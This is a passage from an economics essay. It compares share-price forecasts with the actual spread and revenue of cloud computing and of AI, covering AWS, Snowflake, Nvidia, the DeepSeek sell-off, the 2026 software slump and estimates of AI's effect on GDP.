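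### The first AWS results in April 2015

For nine years, nobody outside Amazon knew how much money AWS made, according to Datamation's *Amazon Breaks Out Cloud Earnings* (2015). Amazon put AWS revenue in a category called "North America, Other", along with much smaller amounts from credit cards and advertising, according to AWSInsider's *Amazon Reveals AWS Cloud Earnings for First Time* (2015). Outsiders could therefore estimate the size of AWS fairly well, but they could not see its profit.

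On 23 April 2015 Amazon reported AWS's results separately for the first time. AWS had sales of $1.57 billion in the quarter, up 49% on a year earlier, and an operating profit of $265 million, a margin of 16.9%, according to CFO (2015). It brought in 7% of Amazon's sales but earned slightly more than the $255 million made by the company as a whole. *Amazon's Web Services boosts 1Q revenue* (2015) reports that investors had been growing restless over Amazon's spending. Amazon's shares rose 7% that evening and were up 14% by the next day's close.

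The revenue roughly matched analysts' estimates, so most of the surprise must have been about profit. Shih (2015) made the same point that day in the title *AMZN 1Q15 includes AWS; size as expected, profitability wasn't, virtuous cycle*. Amazon (2015) counted 483 million shares, including unissued stock awards to staff, so the jump in the share price added about $27 billion to its market value. That is 25 times AWS's yearly operating profit at that quarter's rate, which is close to a full price for the business, as if investors had previously expected it to earn almost nothing. Amazon's overall loss was also smaller than expected, which accounts for some of the jump.

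Three months later AWS reported a profit of $391 million, up from $77 million a year earlier, and Amazon's shares rose 15% in evening trading, according to Fortune's *Whoa, Amazon cloud sales up nearly 82% in second quarter* (2015). That jump, too, was partly a response to a surprise profit for the whole company. Even so, investors seem to have priced in only part of the April news before then.

### No separate price for the cloud

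An investor could try to value AWS by subtracting the value of the rest of Amazon from the value of the whole company. Just before the April report, Amazon was worth about $188 billion, again including staff awards, and everything except AWS had sold about $87 billion over the previous year. If the rest of the company was worth one year's sales, AWS was worth about $101 billion, but at two years' sales AWS was worth only about $14 billion. Ordinary shops trade for less than one year's sales and fast-growing online businesses often trade for more than two, so the whole range was defensible, and a sevenfold range isn't much use as a forecast.

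The other large providers posed the same problem. Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled 73% of the public cloud market at the end of 2022, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Spending Growth Rate Slows But Q4 Still Up By $10 Billion*, and all three had other very large businesses. Google first published its cloud revenue in 2020. Microsoft did not give a yearly dollar figure for its cloud service, Azure, until 2025.

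Rackspace, a Texan company that rented out servers, was the closest to a pure cloud infrastructure share. Its shares reached almost $80 in January 2013. Amazon, Microsoft and Google then cut their prices repeatedly, and in 2016 an investment firm bought Rackspace for $32 a share. AWS's sales grew by 55% that year, so the fall in Rackspace's share price was a misleading guide to the growth of cloud computing.

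The share prices of companies that stood to lose from the cloud were more informative. IBM sold the hardware and services that firms needed to run their own computers. Its shares fell by almost half between March 2013 and February 2016, while the S&P 500 rose by almost a fifth. But IBM's revenue had been shrinking since 2012, so investors were partly reacting to damage that had already begun.

### Multiples, revenue and use

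Specialist software companies, which sell programs over the internet by subscription, have their own share prices. Most of them made losses, so investors compared them by sales multiple, which is enterprise value (market value plus debt minus cash) divided by annual revenue.

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, listed its shares in 2004. At the end of 2006 its market value (issued shares only) was about $4.2 billion, or 8.4 times its revenue. For the shares to return 10% a year over the next ten years, revenue had to grow by about 16% a year, assuming a 25% profit margin and a share price of 20 times earnings at the end of that period. Revenue grew by 33% a year and the shares returned about 22% a year, though the profit margin stayed far below 25%. One successful company is weak evidence of how investors priced young software companies in general.

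Share prices had caught up with cloud use by 2019 and then moved ahead of it. Redpoint Ventures (2023), a venture capital firm, averaged the valuation multiples of an index of cloud and software companies whose revenue was growing by more than 30% a year. The table compares these averages with Synergy Research Group's estimates of worldwide cloud infrastructure revenue and with official surveys of firms.

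| | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales multiple, fast-growing cloud and software companies | 19.5 | 32.4 | 13.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure revenue | $96 billion | $178 billion | $227 billion |
| EU firms that pay for cloud services | 36% (2020) | 42% | 45% (2023) |
| US firms that use the cloud | 34% (2016–18) | 25% (broader question) | no figure |

A better-known benchmark, the BVP Nasdaq Emerging Cloud Index, had a multiple of 15.17 on 9 November 2021, when its companies' sales were growing by 41.4% a year (IBKR Campus, 2022). WisdomTree (2022), which runs a fund that tracks the index, put the average multiple of next year's revenue at about 10.5 in April 2022, 62% below its record of early 2021, which implies a record of about 28. The different dates explain some of the gap between 28 and 15, and a few companies at 50 or 100 times revenue can pull a simple average far above the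 multiple for the index as a whole.

Changing membership also exaggerates the swing. Gardner (2022) argued that multiples for most listed software companies had barely moved in two years, while the indices that track them swung wildly. The companies with the highest multiples fell furthest. SaaS Capital's *2022 Private SaaS Company Valuations* (2022) shows the video-meeting company Zoom falling from 54 times revenue to 11, and Coupa, which sells purchasing software, from 43 to 13. Clouded Judgement (2022), a weekly newsletter on cloud shares, found that by late January 2022 the median multiple was 14% below its August 2019 peak, so the typical company had lost its whole pandemic gain before the Federal Reserve raised interest rates.

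Cloud revenue grew throughout the period. Spending on cloud infrastructure rose by an average of 52% a year over the 2010s, while spending on firms' own data centres rose by 2%, according to Synergy Research Group's *2020* (2021). Synergy's *Total Public Cloud Revenues Jumped 21% in 2022 Surpassing $500 Billion* (2023) reports that even in 2022 the wider cloud market, including software, grew by 21% to $544 billion.

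Surveys of cloud use are harder to interpret. Eurostat's *Cloud computing services used by more than one out of four enterprises* (2018) found that 19% of firms with at least ten workers bought cloud services in 2014, 21% in 2016 and 26% in 2018. Of the 2018 users, 69% had cloud e-mail but only 23% rented computing power, the service AWS was best known for. That was about 6% of all firms of that size. Later figures leave out the United Kingdom, a heavy user, and are a little lower for the same years. ECO News' *35% of Portuguese companies use cloud services* (2021) gives these figures, which show the share rising from 19% in 2016 to 42% in 2021.

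Survey estimates of cloud use by American firms fell by about half while cloud revenue more than tripled, probably because the survey questions changed. *Digitalization, Cloud Computing, and Innovation in U.S. Businesses* (2022) reports that 54% of firms that gave a definite answer in the Census Bureau's survey for 2017 bought at least one cloud service. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports 34% from a differently worded survey covering 2016–18. For 2021 the survey asked about "advanced computing", which includes supercomputers and data storage as well as the cloud, and *Critical and Emerging Technologies by U.S. Businesses* (Kindlon, Rhodes and Anderson, 2024) gives a figure of 25%. Many small firms probably don't think of their online invoicing as advanced computing. A 2020 survey that asked about particular tasks found that 32% of firms shared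 files mainly through the cloud and 14% analysed data there, according to NCSES's *Cloud service purchases share for all companies, by IT function*.

The American firms that used the cloud in 2016–18 were larger than average, making up 34% of firms but employing 62% of workers. *Measuring cloud services use by businesses* points out that such surveys don't measure how much firms use the cloud or spend on it. A firm that moves its e-mail to the cloud counts as a user, and the count doesn't change when it later moves everything else. Revenue is therefore the better measure of diffusion for checking a share price's forecast, and the surveys mainly show how many firms don't yet use the cloud.

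### Interest rates and growth expectations in 2022

Cloud shares lost well over half their value from November 2021 to the end of 2022. The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero to more than 4% in 2022, and the growth that lockdowns had brought to software companies faded. In the present-value formula, higher interest rates raise r, the discount rate, and weaker growth lowers D, the payouts.

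The yield on ten-year American government bonds rose by about 2.3 percentage points in 2022. Suppose the return that investors required from a software company rose by the same amount, from 8% to 10.3% a year. Suppose also that the company pays out nothing for ten years, and that its payouts then grow by 4% a year.

| Change in what investors assume | Effect on the sales multiple |
|---|---|
| Required return of 10.3% for ten years, then 8% again | −19% |
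| Required return of 10.3% for good | −49% |
| Revenue growth of 20% a year for ten years instead of 25% | −34% |
| Higher return for good, and the lower growth | −66% |

The average multiple in Redpoint's index fell by 58% between 2021 and 2022. A lasting rise in the required return could explain most of that fall, and bond investors expected the rise to last, since the thirty-year yield rose almost as much as the ten-year yield. But a moderate rise in rates combined with a moderate cut in expected growth would explain the fall equally well.

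The venture capitalist Tunguz (2022) found that the ten-year yield explained about half of the movement in multiples since 2019. Multiples essentially rose once and fell once in that period, and interest rates went up just as the pandemic boost wore off, so some of the effect attributed to the yield may be due to slower growth.

Analysts' revenue forecasts look only a year or two ahead, so they can't rule out lower expected growth as a cause of the fall in cloud share prices. According to Clouded Judgement, analysts cut the median company's expected revenue for 2023 by only 2% after companies reported their results in autumn 2022. It also reported that at the end of 2022 the median company had grown by 29% over the past year, and that analysts expected 17% for the next. Slowing from 29% to 17% for a single year would make the company worth 9% less, while staying at 17% for ten years would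 make it worth 62% less.

Comparing cloud companies with other technology companies separates the effect of interest rates more clearly from other causes. In December 2021 the companies in the BVP index cost twice as much relative to sales as those in the Nasdaq 100, and a year later almost the same, according to IBKR Campus. Higher rates hurt both groups, but cloud companies more. On the assumptions in the table, a permanent rise to 10.3% takes 37% off the value of a mature company and 49% off that of the software company, making the software company about 19% cheaper relative to the mature one. The actual relative fall was about 50%. The rest, a further fall of almost 40%, must come from something specific to cloud companies, such as lower expected growth or fading enthusiasm. By this rough estimate, rates caused somewhat more than half of the fall in cloud valuations, which is close to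 Tunguz's figure.

Later growth suggests that investors were right to value these companies less highly. Tunguz (2025), in *As the world follows every whisper & rumor from AI*, found that the median listed software company was growing by 13.7% a year and trading at 5.5 times revenue. Price-to-revenue multiples had stayed in a narrow range since 2022. The slowdown that analysts had expected to last one year had become permanent.

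The parts of the rise and fall in cloud shares that came from interest rates were not forecasts about cloud computing. The ten-year yield fell from 1.9% at the end of 2019 to 0.9% a year later, which would have lifted software shares even if investors had not changed their minds about software.

### Snowflake's price and its growth

Snowflake rents out software for storing and analysing data in the cloud. Its shares closed at a peak of about $402 in November 2021, which made the company worth about $123 billion, counting only issued shares. That was about 120 times its revenue of $1.03 billion over the previous year.

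For those investors to earn 10% a year for ten years, Snowflake has to be worth about $319 billion in 2031. At 20 times earnings, that requires a yearly profit of $16 billion, or revenue of $64 billion at a 25% margin. Revenue has to grow 62-fold, or by 51% a year. If share grants to staff also increase the total number of shares by 2% a year, Snowflake needs revenue of about $78 billion. Hardly any company in Ofek and Richardson's comparison data had grown that fast for ten years.

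Snowflake's revenue in the year to October 2025 was $4.4 billion. It had grown by 44% a year for four years, which very few companies manage, but was still 18% below the required path. To catch up by 2031, it would have to grow by 56% a year, and by late 2025 its growth had slowed to 29%. The company was still making a loss and paid staff in shares worth about 40% of its revenue, so the 25% margin is a generous assumption.

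If investors in 2021 wanted a return of only 8% a year and expected the shares to sell for 40 times earnings in 2031, the required growth drops to 38% a year. Snowflake grew faster than that for the first four years, but at its late-2025 pace it would fall short by 2031.

At the end of 2022, thirteen months after the peak, Snowflake's shares cost about $144, and its revenue had grown by 81% in a year. By the same calculation, with a 10% return and a final multiple of 20, revenue had to grow by 29% a year to justify that price. Over the next three years it grew by 33% a year.

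Zoom also fell short of the growth its share price required, but for a different reason. At the end of January 2021 it was worth about $109 billion, which on the same assumptions required growth of about 36% a year for ten years. Revenue rose 55% in the first year and then by 3–7% a year, to about $4.9 billion in the year to January 2026. People kept meeting by video, as investors expected. But Microsoft included its own product, Teams, in the office software that most large firms already bought, so Zoom could not charge for much of the use it had helped to create.

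### Too low at first, then too high

Investors were slow to price in the shift to cloud computing, but by 2021 few of them doubted that firms would move more of their computing to the cloud. Firms have since done so, and the share of EU firms paying for cloud services rose to 45.3% in 2023 and 52.7% in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus enterprises keep pace with EU shift to cloud services* (2026).

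At the peak, share prices forecast too much growth for cloud companies, though the error was much smaller than in 2000. The BVP index as a whole traded at 15.17 times sales. Under the usual assumptions of a 10% return, a 25% margin and a final price of 20 times earnings, that required revenue to grow about 23% a year for ten years. By October 2025 the median company was growing 14% a year. BVP, the venture firm behind the index, has given an average of 19.8% for its members, which is also below the required rate. After the fall, the median multiple of 5.2 times sales required growth of only about 12% a year, and the median company has so far grown slightly faster than that.

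Investors' main mistake in 2021 was about timing. Lockdowns pushed firms into the cloud sooner than they had planned, and investors expected the faster growth to last. The share of EU firms using the cloud rose by six percentage points between 2020 and 2021, then by less than two points a year until 2023.

Much of the profit went to companies whose shares investors did not think of as cloud shares. Amazon kept 32–33% of the cloud infrastructure market through 2021, and Microsoft gained almost nine percentage points in four years to reach 21%, according to Synergy Research Group's *As Quarterly Cloud Spending Jumps to Over $50B, Microsoft Looms Larger* (2022). Microsoft's share price was lower at the end of 2012, almost three years after Azure went on sale, than at the end of 2006, but it rose ninefold over the next ten years. Coupa, a cloud software company once worth 43 times its revenue,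 agreed in December 2022 to be bought for $8 billion, at less than a quarter of its peak share price.

Share prices lagged the spread of cloud computing in the early years, as far as anyone can interpret them. Someone who bought Amazon shares the day before Amazon's April 2015 report and held them until the end of 2022 earned about 21% a year, roughly twice the return on the S&P 500, even though the shares halved in 2022. But investors already knew how much customers were spending on AWS. They had missed that Amazon could keep a good part of that spending as profit. In 2021 they made the opposite mistake with specialist cloud companies, paying for profits that many of those companies have yet to earn.

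## AI shares, AI revenue and AI use from 2022 to mid-2026

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Investors who wanted to bet on the technology behind it had an easier choice than those who had wanted to bet on the cloud in 2006, because Nvidia made the chips that nearly every AI developer bought and published its sales every quarter. Nvidia's market value, counting only issued shares, rose from about $420 billion on the day of ChatGPT's release to $5 trillion on 29 October 2025.

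Furman (2026) calculated in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. These figures imply that the seven grew from about a seventh of the market to about a quarter.

### Nvidia's sales against the forecasts

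Investors badly underestimated Nvidia in 2022. At a market value of $420 billion, a return of 10% a year for ten years required Nvidia to earn about $54 billion in 2032, assuming the shares traded at 20 times earnings that year. Nvidia earned $73 billion in the year to January 2025 and $120 billion the following year.

Even so, Nvidia's share price rose before its sales did. By 24 May 2023 the shares had risen 80%, although revenue in the latest quarter was 13% lower than a year earlier. That evening the company forecast $11 billion of revenue for the next quarter, when analysts had expected $7.2 billion. For five of Nvidia's reports, the table compares forecasts of the next quarter's revenue with the revenue Nvidia then earned.

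| Date of report | Analysts' forecast | Nvidia's forecast | Actual revenue | Share price the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2023 | $7.2 billion | $11.0 billion | $13.5 billion | +24% |
| 21 February 2024 | $22.2 billion | $24.0 billion | $26.0 billion | +16% |
| 28 August 2024 | $31.7 billion | $32.5 billion | $35.1 billion | −6% |
| 26 February 2025 | $41.8 billion | $43.0 billion | $44.1 billion | −8% |
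| 19 November 2025 | $61.7 billion | $65.0 billion | $68.1 billion | −3% |

Just before Nvidia's May 2023 report, its shares cost more than 60 times the profit analysts expected for the year, a multiple that resembled those of 1999. They turned out to cost 26 times the profit Nvidia made that year. The high multiple was a poor warning here because analysts' profit forecasts were far too low.

From August 2024 Nvidia kept beating the published forecasts, but its shares often fell the next day, as they did after the last three reports in the table. Investors evidently expected more than analysts forecast, so the gap between forecast and actual revenue overstates how surprised they were. Between the February 2024 and November 2025 reports, the share price rose 2.8-fold and yearly profit 3.3-fold, so buyers were paying slightly less for each dollar of profit by the end.

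Nvidia's profit is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, though, because its customers pay when they build a data centre, whether or not anyone later uses it. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $155 billion in 2022, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. The companies' forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion. Investors were right about Nvidia's sales because these five companies had made the same forecast about AI and acted on it. Cisco's sales looked just as solid in 2000, before network operators stopped buying its equipment.

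Those five companies could at first pay for the buildout from their own earnings, which the network operators of the 1990s could not. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that their capital spending will exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. The companies are relying more on leases, joint ventures and private lenders, so future chip orders depend more on what lenders think of AI.

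### Winners, losers and companies that use AI

Investors were worse at picking winners among the companies that build AI. UCLA Anderson Review's *They’re Calling It the AI Bull Market* describes Alphabet as a potential loser from generative AI at first, which is AI that produces text, images or code. Alphabet's shares fell almost 8% in one day in February 2023 after its new chatbot made a mistake in a demonstration. Between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2025, Alphabet's shares tripled, while shares in Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, nearly doubled.

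Share prices did better at forecasting the decline of at least one company hurt by AI. Chegg sold homework help to students, and in May 2023 it said that ChatGPT was reducing the number of new customers it gained. Its shares lost almost half their value the next day. Its revenue in 2024 was a fifth lower than in 2022.

Most companies neither build AI nor compete with it directly, but they employ people whose work it might do. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) rated each company's exposure by estimating how much of the work in each occupation generative AI could do and applying those estimates to the company's mix of occupations. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, a portfolio that bought shares in the most exposed companies and sold short the least exposed earned 5%. In a 2024 version of the study, Eisfeldt and colleagues put the return at 0.44%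 a day and found a larger effect among companies with more data of their own.

This is an event study, so the assumed discount rate hardly matters. Investors seem to have bet that exposed companies would save on labour, and hiring and profits after the release fit that reading. The bet was modest. Suppose a company spends half its revenue on staff and keeps 10% as profit. Cutting its staff by 0.7% would raise its profit by 3.5%, provided competitors did not force it to pass the saving on to customers.

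Exposure only moderately predicted who would use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers between August 2025 and May 2026 and compared their AI use with several exposure scores from other researchers, which resemble the one Eisfeldt and colleagues built. The scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations. Medical secretaries used AI at a rate of 17%, against a predicted 61%, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). An investor who bought companies with many medical secretaries in December 2022 correctly judged what the software could do but overestimated how soon hospitals and clinics would let it do that work.

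### The fall in Nvidia on 27 January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's best public model. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost $5.6 million, a small fraction of what American companies were thought to spend. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the most any company had lost in one day.

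Shares in companies that sold electricity to data centres fell even more that day, with Vistra down 28% and Constellation Energy down 21%. But Salesforce, which has to buy computing power to add AI to its software, gained 4%, and Apple gained 3%. Investors were forecasting that AI would become cheaper, which would help the companies that use it and hurt those that supply its machines and electricity.

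Cheaper AI reduces spending on chips only if use grows more slowly than the cost falls. If a task takes a tenth of the computing power, the world needs fewer chips only if people run less than ten times as many tasks. Efficiency gains like DeepSeek's were also normal. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, cites an estimate that better algorithms triple the efficiency of models every year. At that rate, use has to triple each year to keep the same chips busy.

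Use evidently grew by more than that, or at least the companies buying chips expected it to. Within two weeks Alphabet and Amazon announced much higher capital spending for 2025, and the five companies in Wachter and Wachter's count raised their total capital spending by 69% that year. In January 2025 analysts expected Nvidia to sell just under $200 billion of products in the year to January 2026. It sold $216 billion, although it lost most of its Chinese market to American export controls. Nvidia's shares returned to their old price in June 2025, after a separate fall over tariffs in April.

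Investors got the direction of chip demand wrong, judging by the next 18 months. Their reaction may still have been reasonable, because a one-in-three chance of Nvidia losing half its value would justify a 17% fall, and a one-in-three chance usually doesn't come true. The timing is harder to defend. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure in late December, a month before the fall, and the figure left out earlier experiments and the price of the chips. Share prices moved only after DeepSeek's app had become the most downloaded in the United States. Investors seem to have reacted more to the attention than to the information. This fits a remark in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) that financial markets have responded strongly to changes in the AI narrative.

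### The fall in software shares in early 2026

A year later, share prices fell at the companies that investors had expected to benefit from cheap AI. On 30 January 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released add-ons that let its AI agent (a program that carries out tasks of many steps by itself) do specialist office work, including legal work. On 3 February shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell about 16%, and within about a week American software companies lost roughly $800 billion of market value. An index fund of software shares was about 30% below its high of the previous autumn.

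Investors feared that firms might replace specialist programs with a general agent or software written by one. They also feared that customers needing fewer staff would buy fewer subscriptions, since most software companies charge for each user. This was the first time in the AI boom that investors had sold a whole sector because AI might replace its products. In the bubbles that Haddad and colleagues studied, the shares of likely losers did not fall, so investors seem to have weighed the winners' gains against the losers' losses more carefully this time.

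Investors were not very selective in what they sold. In the study by Eisfeldt and colleagues, exposed companies with large stores of data had gained the most from ChatGPT three years earlier. Thomson Reuters owns such data, yet its shares were among those that fell furthest.

Little had happened to software sales by mid-2026. Salesforce forecast revenue growth of 10–11% for its next financial year, partly from an acquisition. Carollo and colleagues found that software prices had risen, possibly because companies had added AI features, whereas cheap competition from agents should push prices down. They also found that the companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. That finding fits equally well with agents taking business from older software companies and with customers spending more on both AI and older software.

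None of this shows that the investors who sold were wrong. For a software company whose payouts will grow by 6% a year for ever, at a required return of 10%, about 69% of the value comes from payouts more than ten years away. Its shares would therefore fall by 30% if investors still expected the same payouts for the next ten years but now saw a 43% chance that they would stop after that. Results for the first half of 2026 can't test that belief, and the later jump in what agents could do made it more reasonable.

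### Capability, use and revenue side by side

The Remote Labor Index is a good measure of that jump because it tests AI agents on freelance projects that somebody paid for. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model.

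| | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | |
| Freelance projects that the best agent completed | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| **Use in the United States** | | |
| Adults under 65 who use generative AI | 45% (August 2024) | 62% (May 2026) |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 33% (August 2024) | 45% (May 2026) |
| Firms that use AI in any part of the business | 18% (end of 2025) | 20% (May 2026) |
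| **Revenue** | | |
| Nvidia, per year | $61 billion (to January 2024) | $216 billion (to January 2026) |
| Amazon's and Google's cloud services, per year | $106 billion (2022) | $187 billion (2025) |
| Anthropic, at the current yearly rate | $9 billion (end of 2025) | $30 billion (April 2026) |

The capability score rose sixteenfold in little more than a year, far faster than any measure of use. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), which publishes the figures that Bick and colleagues collect, shows the share of workers using AI slipping to 31% in late 2024, then rising by about two to three points a quarter. If use follows a logistic curve that levels off only when every worker uses AI, the pace since 2024 would bring it to three-quarters of workers around the end of 2030. Nobody knows the actual ceiling, which was also a problem in every earlier boom.

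Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the question asked. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 17–20% between December 2025 and May 2026, counting firms that had used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and the share on that measure was about 9% in mid-2025. Most of the apparent doubling in late 2025 therefore comes from the change in wording. The share was already growing before then, and Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that it rose by 68% in the year to September 2025.

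*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, a much higher figure than the Census one, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The survey counts older kinds of AI, such as machine learning for data processing, and can include firms that had not used any AI in the past fortnight. The Census figure also counts a shop with two employees the same as a bank. Weighting by employment raises it from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper.

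Firms have forecast their own use of AI more accurately than most investors forecast the spread of new technology in earlier booms. At the start of 2025, about 9% of American firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about 9% did, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In December 2025, 21% expected to be using it in six months, and in early May 2026, 19.8% were. These forecasts cover six months, however, while share prices depend on the next few decades.

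Firms still make limited use of AI. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for 1.5 hours a week on average, and about nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. Bick and colleagues describe use as widespread but shallow. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but no task is done with AI by more than 70% of the people who do it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that only about a quarter of users use AI daily, and that use at work fell in one recent survey but rose in two others.

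Revenue grew much faster than the number of users. Some of the growth came from heavier use by a few customers, above all programmers, which is how Anthropic could triple its sales in about four months. But the largest revenue is Nvidia's, which reflects spending on new capacity. Between 2022 and 2025, Amazon and Google together added about $81 billion to their yearly cloud revenue and about $128 billion to their yearly capital spending. Some of the new revenue was unrelated to AI, and some of Amazon's spending went on warehouses. Revenue also follows capacity with a delay, so the gap does not prove overbuilding. It does mean that AI share prices in mid-2026 depended on customers who had not yet started paying.

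### The growth that capital spending implies

Wachter and Wachter infer a forecast from what companies spend on data centres, a method economists call revealed preference. A company that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres must expect to earn that money back, so the amount it spends reveals how productive it thinks they will be. The method uses the decisions of managers, who know more about AI than most shareholders do and could bankrupt their companies by being wrong.

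The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each sector's output depends on its capital and productivity, and its companies add capital until one more dollar of it earns just enough to cover depreciation and the return investors require. The amount of capital they want is therefore proportional to the sector's productivity. If AI becomes twice as productive, AI companies want twice as many data centres.

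The calculation then has three inputs. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, and AI equipment is assumed to lose a quarter of its value each year. If the spending in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment, the companies owned $155 billion ÷ 0.25, or $620 billion, of it. From 2024 to 2027 they will spend about $2,452 billion, including an estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. That money has to pay for the jump in capital and for replacing equipment in all four years. If m is the factor by which productivity jumped:

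m = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 1 − 0.25) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

So the spending makes sense only if AI is, or soon will be, about 2.7 times as productive as it was before 2024. That increase alone would add about five percentage points to GDP by 2030.

Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% chance. That gives a 25% chance of no more jumps, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. With two, GDP would be 58 points higher by 2030, and AI would make up 39% of the economy, compared with 8% if there are none. Only the first jump comes from the spending data. The 50% is an assumption that expresses complete uncertainty.

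The first jump is less certain than it looks, because m falls to about 2.4 if spending in 2027 only matches 2026. The method also has a joint-hypothesis problem, because Wachter and Wachter assume that the return investors require did not change between 2022 and 2027, so it drops out of the calculation. If the required return fell from 15% to 12%, companies would want about 12% more capital with no improvement in AI, and m would again be about 2.4.

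A bigger worry is that managers can all make the same mistake. Wachter and Wachter accept this and cite the fibre networks of the 1990s. Their method would have found a large jump in the productivity of fibre if applied to those networks in 1999, and the unused capacity would have counted as evidence for it. They also accept that rivals may each build as if they will win, and so build too much between them.

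Their own figures suggest that something like this is happening. The jump is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Some of the gap arises because Oracle started from only $5 billion of spending a year, while Amazon's $64 billion included warehouses. But all five use much the same technology, so differences this large probably also reflect how much of the market each hopes to win. This is the adding-up problem again, with managers in place of shareholders. Cautious managers, or a company that holds back to keep prices high, would push the estimate the other way.

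For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the chance of a jump in productivity. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500 index paid dividends worth 1.06% of their market value. If investors require a return of about 8% a year after inflation, dividends have to grow by about 7% a year to provide the rest. A jump raises productivity by 170%, so growth of 7% a year corresponds to a 4% chance of a jump each year.

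I would put little weight on that 4%.

It applies the growth of the whole market to the AI sector alone. It also leaves out share buybacks, though American companies now spend more on them than on dividends. Counting buybacks lowers the required growth to about 5% a year and lowers the chance of a jump to about 3%, before allowing for growth unrelated to AI.

### The effect on GDP so far

Furman's estimate of AI's effect on the American economy so far is far smaller. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to simulate the years since mid-2024 with and without the extra spending on data centres. By the third quarter of 2026 that spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Furman assumes that imports make up three-quarters of the extra spending, and imports don't count towards American output.

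Including the rise in share prices doubles the effect to about 0.6%, because households spend more when their shares are worth more. Half of AI's measured contribution to GDP therefore comes from investors' optimism, so GDP growth is poor evidence that the optimism is justified. In Furman's simulation, if the AI build-out and the share gains both disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after.

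He left out any productivity gain from using AI, which he calls "debatable and not large" so far. His estimate and Wachter and Wachter's five points can both be right, since his covers spending up to 2026 and theirs covers output by 2030. Executives' forecasts fall in between. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise output at their firms by 0.8% and productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, with American executives expecting a 2.25% productivity gain. Nine in ten of the same firms had seen no gain yet. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, that measured gains lag behind the ones executives perceive.

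### Organisations as the limit on speed

Wachter and Wachter's model leaves out the years that firms can take to retrain staff or rewrite their procedures. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that these delays will determine how quickly AI transforms society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations change more slowly than the technology. Two of them made the same case in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

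Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. They want regulators and hospitals to find faster ways to test drugs, since more capable AI does little for patients until that happens. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI systems with high test scores will do as well at open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

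Bick and colleagues found that AI use falls short of predictions in clerical work, where privacy rules and compliance limit it, and exceeds them in jobs that let workers choose their own methods. Special education teachers and office machine repairers use AI at about twice the predicted rate. The same software is available to all these workers, so the difference probably comes from their workplaces.

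AI use could spread faster for two reasons. Workers may use AI more as they learn, since Bick and colleagues found that those who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. New firms can also take business from slow ones, as Microsoft and Apple did from established computer companies. If an agent can finish two-fifths of freelance projects to a professional standard, a small new firm can sell that work without waiting for a large one to reorganise. Neither effect was visible in the figures for firms by mid-2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use rose among larger firms but did not change significantly among those with fewer than 20 employees.

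For shareholders the disagreement is mainly about timing, because a delay in profits lowers a share's value even if every forecast of AI's eventual use is right. Nvidia would be hurt last, because its customers have already paid for their chips. Those customers would be hurt first, as their equipment loses about a quarter of its value every year, whereas the fibre laid in the 1990s could stay in the ground until someone else bought it and put it to use.

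## Statistical tests for a bubble in AI shares

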